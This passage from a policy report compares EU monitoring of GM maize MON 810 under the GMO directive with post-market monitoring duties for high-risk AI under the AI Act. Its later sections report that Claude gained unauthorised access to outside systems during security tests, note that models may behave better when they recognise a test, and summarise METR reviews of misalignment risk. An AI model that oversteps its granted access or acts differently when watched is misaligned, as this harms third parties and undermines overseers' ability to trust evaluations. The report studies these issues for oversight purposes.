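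Messéan and colleagues accept these limits but think the networks could provide early signals for others to investigate. The main obstacle seems to be that the company must carry out surveillance but does not control the networks, which have their own purposes and no duty to monitor GMOs.

### GMOs approved only for import

Most GMOs on the EU market are imported as food, feed or raw material and cannot legally be grown there. They are most likely to enter the environment when spilled seed sprouts near a port, road or processing plant. EFSA therefore advised in 2006 that the extent of surveillance should depend on exposure. Products without living GMO material don't need an environmental monitoring plan. If imported seed could escape and establish itself, the company should have systems to contain it.

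The people who ship, store and process the grain are best placed to notice a spill. In 2011, Züghart and colleagues reported that surveillance of these imports relied mainly on three European trade associations, representing grain traders, oilseed processors and storage firms. The monitoring plans and annual reports did not name the member companies that had taken part. They also omitted the methods, locations and detailed results, so regulators could not verify the findings. A report of no harm might therefore be based on checks by many companies or by hardly any.

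For GM carnations, the company asked breeders and botanists to report any unusual hybrids they came across. They had the right expertise but had not formally committed to doing so, so the results depended on chance. The arrangements for imported crops may have improved since then. The annex that member states endorsed in 2025 at least describes the usual methods of surveillance.

### EFSA's proposal to do less

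In 2026, Messéan and colleagues proposed reducing general surveillance of MON 810 to a stronger complaint system and yearly literature searches. Existing plant health and pest monitoring networks could support the complaint system. This would drop the farmer questionnaire, which the company had already proposed replacing with complaints. EFSA attached conditions, including clearer thresholds for reporting, better training for farmers and more transparent literature searches.

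EFSA argues that more than two decades of cultivation have produced no evidence of unexpected environmental harm, and that surveillance should concentrate on gathering relevant data. Complaints also have a statistical advantage over random surveys when a problem affects few farms. If a problem affected 10 of Spain's roughly 4,100 MON 810 farms, a random sample of 250 would have a 47% chance of including at least one of them. A complaint system could reveal the problem if any one of the ten farmers reported it.

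However, the clean record comes partly from methods that could not have detected many kinds of harm. A lack of complaints is harder to interpret than a completed survey, because nobody knows how many farmers looked for problems or knew what to report. The questionnaire also supplies Spain's figures on refuge compliance, although Spain says inspections could provide some of this information. Exposure is growing, as the area under MON 810 rose by about 46% in 2024.

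The proposal is also hard to reconcile with EFSA's other advice. The same assessment lists surveying Portuguese farmers among its priorities, which makes sense only if the questionnaire continues until the complaint system has improved. Keeping the questionnaire until then would be prudent, because EFSA cannot yet judge whether complaints work and so has no basis for relying on them more heavily.

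Dropping the questionnaire later would lose little information about wildlife, because it collects hardly any. Neither version of general surveillance would supply the missing information. Spain's work on pollinator networks might, but EFSA acknowledges that developing such networks would require coordination beyond GMO law.

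## How do the AI Act's monitoring duties compare?

Under both the AI Act and the GMO rules, the company that sells the product monitors it in use, following a plan the company wrote. But under the AI Act, no authority has to approve the plan, the company does not have to publish its results, and the article on monitoring does not expressly require a search for unpredicted harms. AI companies could still learn more than seed companies do, because many AI systems keep a record of what they did.

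### What Article 72 requires

The monitoring duty falls on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or has it developed and places it on the market. It covers high-risk AI systems, those used for purposes or in products, such as recruitment or medical devices, for which the Act sets its strictest requirements short of prohibition.

Under Article 72 of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026 (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*), providers of high-risk systems must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers (the organisations that use the system) or from other sources. It must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, accuracy and human oversight. Police forces need not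 share sensitive operational data, so providers may have the least information about some uses where mistakes are especially serious.

The provider must write a monitoring plan and keep it in the system's technical documentation. The original *Article 72* required the European Commission to adopt a binding template, with a list of elements for every plan, by 2 February 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that requirement, and the Commission now has to publish only guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The legislators wanted binding rules only where strictly necessary, and saw an additional benefit in letting providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. Regulators may find it harder to compare providers' plans as a result.

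The same regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 72 is in a different chapter, which was not postponed. But the postponed chapter contains both the definition of a high-risk system and the requirements a provider must check its system against, so in practice monitoring cannot start until that chapter applies.

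Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the monitoring duty as long as its design stays the same. MON 810 is in a similar position, since its consent predates the current GMO directive.

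### Serious incidents and general-purpose models

Article 73 of the AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must report an incident as soon as they establish that their system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must then investigate the incident.

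The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies once harm has happened, whereas the GMO directive requires a response to new information about risk. Article 20 of the AI Act is closer to the directive. It requires a provider that learns its system presents a risk to immediately investigate and inform the authorities.

General-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and underlie products such as chatbots, have separate rules. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also track and report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025.

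Article 55 does not mention a monitoring plan. A voluntary code of practice fills part of the gap. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to monitoring their models after release and, in many cases, to having them assessed by independent external evaluators. Companies that provide the most capable models have the broadest duties on risk, but the details of their monitoring come mostly from this voluntary code.

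### The two regimes side by side

| | GMOs | High-risk AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the plan? | The national authority, or the EU if other countries object | Nobody under Article 72; an outside body may see it where the Act requires third-party assessment |
| Predicted harms | Case-specific monitoring, where the risk assessment calls for it | Checks that the system still meets the Act's requirements |
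| Unpredicted harms | General surveillance in every plan | No separate duty |
| Baseline | Guidance asks for one before monitoring starts, or for comparison areas | None required by Article 72 |
| Publication | Results must be public | Not required by Article 72 |
| Outside review | Authorities receive reports; EFSA assesses those on MON 810 | No routine review; authorities can demand documents and investigate |
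| Renewal | First approval lasts at most ten years | No approval to renew; a substantial modification requires a new assessment |
| Power to change the plan | The authority may adapt it after the first monitoring period | No specific power in Article 72; authorities can order a provider to correct a breach |

The GMO column describes what the law requires, but practice has been weaker. MON 810's renewal has been pending for years, and EFSA has no power to enforce its advice.

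AI regulators also have considerable powers once they suspect a problem. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Under the 2026 regulation, it can inspect premises, order access to a system, appoint independent auditors and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of continued defiance. But a regulator needs some reason to suspect a problem, and Article 72 does not require the provider to send it regular reports.

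### Does Article 72 contain general surveillance?

The Act defines post-market monitoring broadly, as collecting and reviewing "experience gained from the use" of AI systems to identify any need for corrective or preventive action. That experience could include an unpredicted harm. Article 72 also requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems "where relevant".

The operative duty is narrower. The provider collects performance data to check compliance with a list of requirements, much as case-specific monitoring starts from a list of predicted harms. But one of those requirements, Article 9 on risk management, obliges providers to use the monitoring data to evaluate "other risks possibly arising", in addition to the risks they already know or can reasonably foresee. A provider that notices a new risk therefore cannot ignore it on the grounds that its original assessment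 left it out.

This falls short of the general surveillance required for GMOs. Annex VII of the GMO directive makes the search for unpredicted harm a separate objective, whereas under the AI Act providers must consider what turns up in data they collected for another purpose. Article 9 also covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users better information.

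Harms that arise across many users are especially easy to miss. Suppose a recruitment filter wrongly rejects 10% of qualified candidates, and a qualified candidate applies to five employers. If the employers use different filters that err independently, the chance that all five reject the candidate is 1 in 100,000. If they all use the same filter and it repeats the same mistake, the chance is 1 in 10. The error rate at each employer is 10% in both cases, so performance data from individual employers would not reveal the difference. The GMO directive covers cumulative effects, but the AI Act has no clear equivalent unless regulators read its clause on interactions broadly.

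### An invented example: a recruitment filter

Suppose a company sells large employers a filter that reads job applications and rejects those it rates as unsuitable. In tests before sale, the filter rejected 10% of qualified candidates. The company has now updated the filter and wants to know whether that rate has risen to 12%.

With a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size), the number of qualified candidates needed in each group, before and after the update, is approximately:

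n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88] / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

A popular filter could process that many in days. Its logs would show exactly whom it rejected, but not which of them were qualified, because employers see only how well the people they hire perform. Rejected candidates can't easily complain, because a rejection letter looks the same whether or not the filter made a mistake.

Reviewers therefore have to check which applicants are qualified. If one in five is, they must read about 19,000 applications per group to find 3,800 qualified candidates. At ten minutes per application, both groups together would take more than 6,000 hours. Detecting the same rise within a minority that makes up a tenth of qualified candidates would take ten times as many applications, unless the company could identify that minority's applications in advance. That might require data on ethnicity or health,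 which EU law restricts. The 2026 regulation lets providers use such data to detect bias only if other data is not enough, and they must delete it afterwards.

The company can test an update with far fewer reviews by running the old and new versions on the same stored applications and reviewing only those on which they disagree. Suppose the new version rejects 4% of qualified candidates whom the old one passed, and passes 2% whom the old one rejected. About 70 such disagreements would be enough to detect the imbalance with the same significance and power. If the versions disagree as often about unqualified applicants as about qualified ones, reviewers would have to read about 350 applications instead of 38,000.

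Running the same stored job applications through the old and new versions of a hiring system can show whether an update caused harm. A seed company has no comparable method, since it cannot grow two crops in the same field in the same season. But the comparison would miss a rise in harm that came from a change in who applies, and it requires stored applications that employers may have to delete under data protection law.

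Article 72 does not require the company to run either test. Like the GMO guidance, it does not specify how small a change the monitoring must be able to detect. A company could track complaints and processing errors, find no problems, and never measure wrongful rejections.

### Where the comparison holds

In both regimes, the company that profits from the product designs the monitoring and interprets the results first. It also depends on its customers for data. A seed company needs farmers to answer questionnaires, and the provider of an AI hiring tool needs employers to check a sample of rejected candidates. This extra work brings the customers little direct benefit.

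Baselines are also weak, because few employers know how many good candidates their recruiters wrongly rejected before they bought a filter. Without that figure, they can't tell whether a 10% error rate is an improvement or a serious deterioration. Even if the rate rises, it may be hard to establish whether the cause is the update, a new job advertisement, a change in the labour market or an employer's decision to set a stricter threshold. Ecologists have the same difficulty explaining a fall in insect numbers.

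### Where it breaks down

The biggest practical difference is that an AI company can often search its old logs to answer a new question, whereas a seed company cannot go back and count the moths that lived beside its maize five years ago. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an example from testing in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A fourth incident, from January 2026, was in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

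Few environmental programmes could revisit their evidence on that scale. Even so, Anthropic discovered the fourth incident about seven months late, after it found the missing transcripts while preparing material for outside evaluators. Those transcripts came from testing and training, whereas using customers' data raises privacy problems. A log of what a system did also may not show how it affected people.

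Updates make monitoring harder. MON 810 is essentially the same product that the EU approved in 1998, so evidence from one season remains relevant to the next. But a provider may change an AI system every few weeks. If the recruitment filter handled 2,000 qualified candidates a month, the company would need almost two months of data on each version for the simple before-and-after comparison, and might have replaced the new version by then.

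An AI system can be easier or harder to withdraw than a crop. A company that hosts its system on its own servers can switch it off for every customer at once, though this does not undo decisions the system has already influenced. A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) cannot recall the copies, and it receives no logs from people who run the model on their own computers. Open-weight models are therefore harder to withdraw than MON 810 maize, because farmers normally buy new maize seed each year, so halting sales would largely end cultivation.

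The comparison is weakest where a model can recognise a test. Maize makes the same toxin in a trial plot as on a farm, but an AI model may behave better when it suspects that someone is testing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The security incidents show that a model can also do harm when it mistakes a real setting for a simulated one. The company's testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but it had access to the open internet. Pre-release tests therefore predict a model's later behaviour less reliably than field trials predict a crop's, so monitoring in real use is more important.

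### A voluntary counterpart to EFSA's reviews

The Article 72 duties have no record of outside review yet, but some AI companies already invite outsiders to examine their claims about risk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Those reports concern catastrophic harm from the company's models rather than the performance of a recruitment filter, but METR's role resembles EFSA's in assessing the MON 810 reports.

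*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. EFSA raises much the same doubt about the seed company's methods in its reviews of MON 810.

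METR was faster than EFSA. It published this review on 20 October, about two months after a report dated August, whereas EFSA's latest assessment of MON 810 came more than eight months after the company's report. But METR was less independent than a public body. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions.

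That changed in November, after Anthropic began giving METR deeper access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's and will publish its results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help rival developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

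Deeper access also led to a more specific disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. As with the detection limits for resistant corn borers, such a threshold is useful only if someone notices in time that it has been crossed. Like EFSA, METR can criticise a company's reading of the evidence but cannot make the company act.

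### Earlier comparisons of GMOs and AI

Several writers have looked to gene technology for lessons about AI. *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* likens the two technologies in their great promise and in the fears of catastrophe that surround them. Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* considers the governance of genome editing in medicine and farming. IDM's *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years* proposes Australia's gene technology regulator as a model and objects that the country's draft AI rules would let developers decide whether their own systems were high-risk.

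These works approach the subject through precaution, testing and licensing. This report compares Annex VII with Article 72 point by point, working directly from the legal texts. Drug and medical-device regulation are the more usual models for monitoring AI, and Article 72 already lets device manufacturers build AI monitoring into the systems that device law requires, provided the protection is equivalent.
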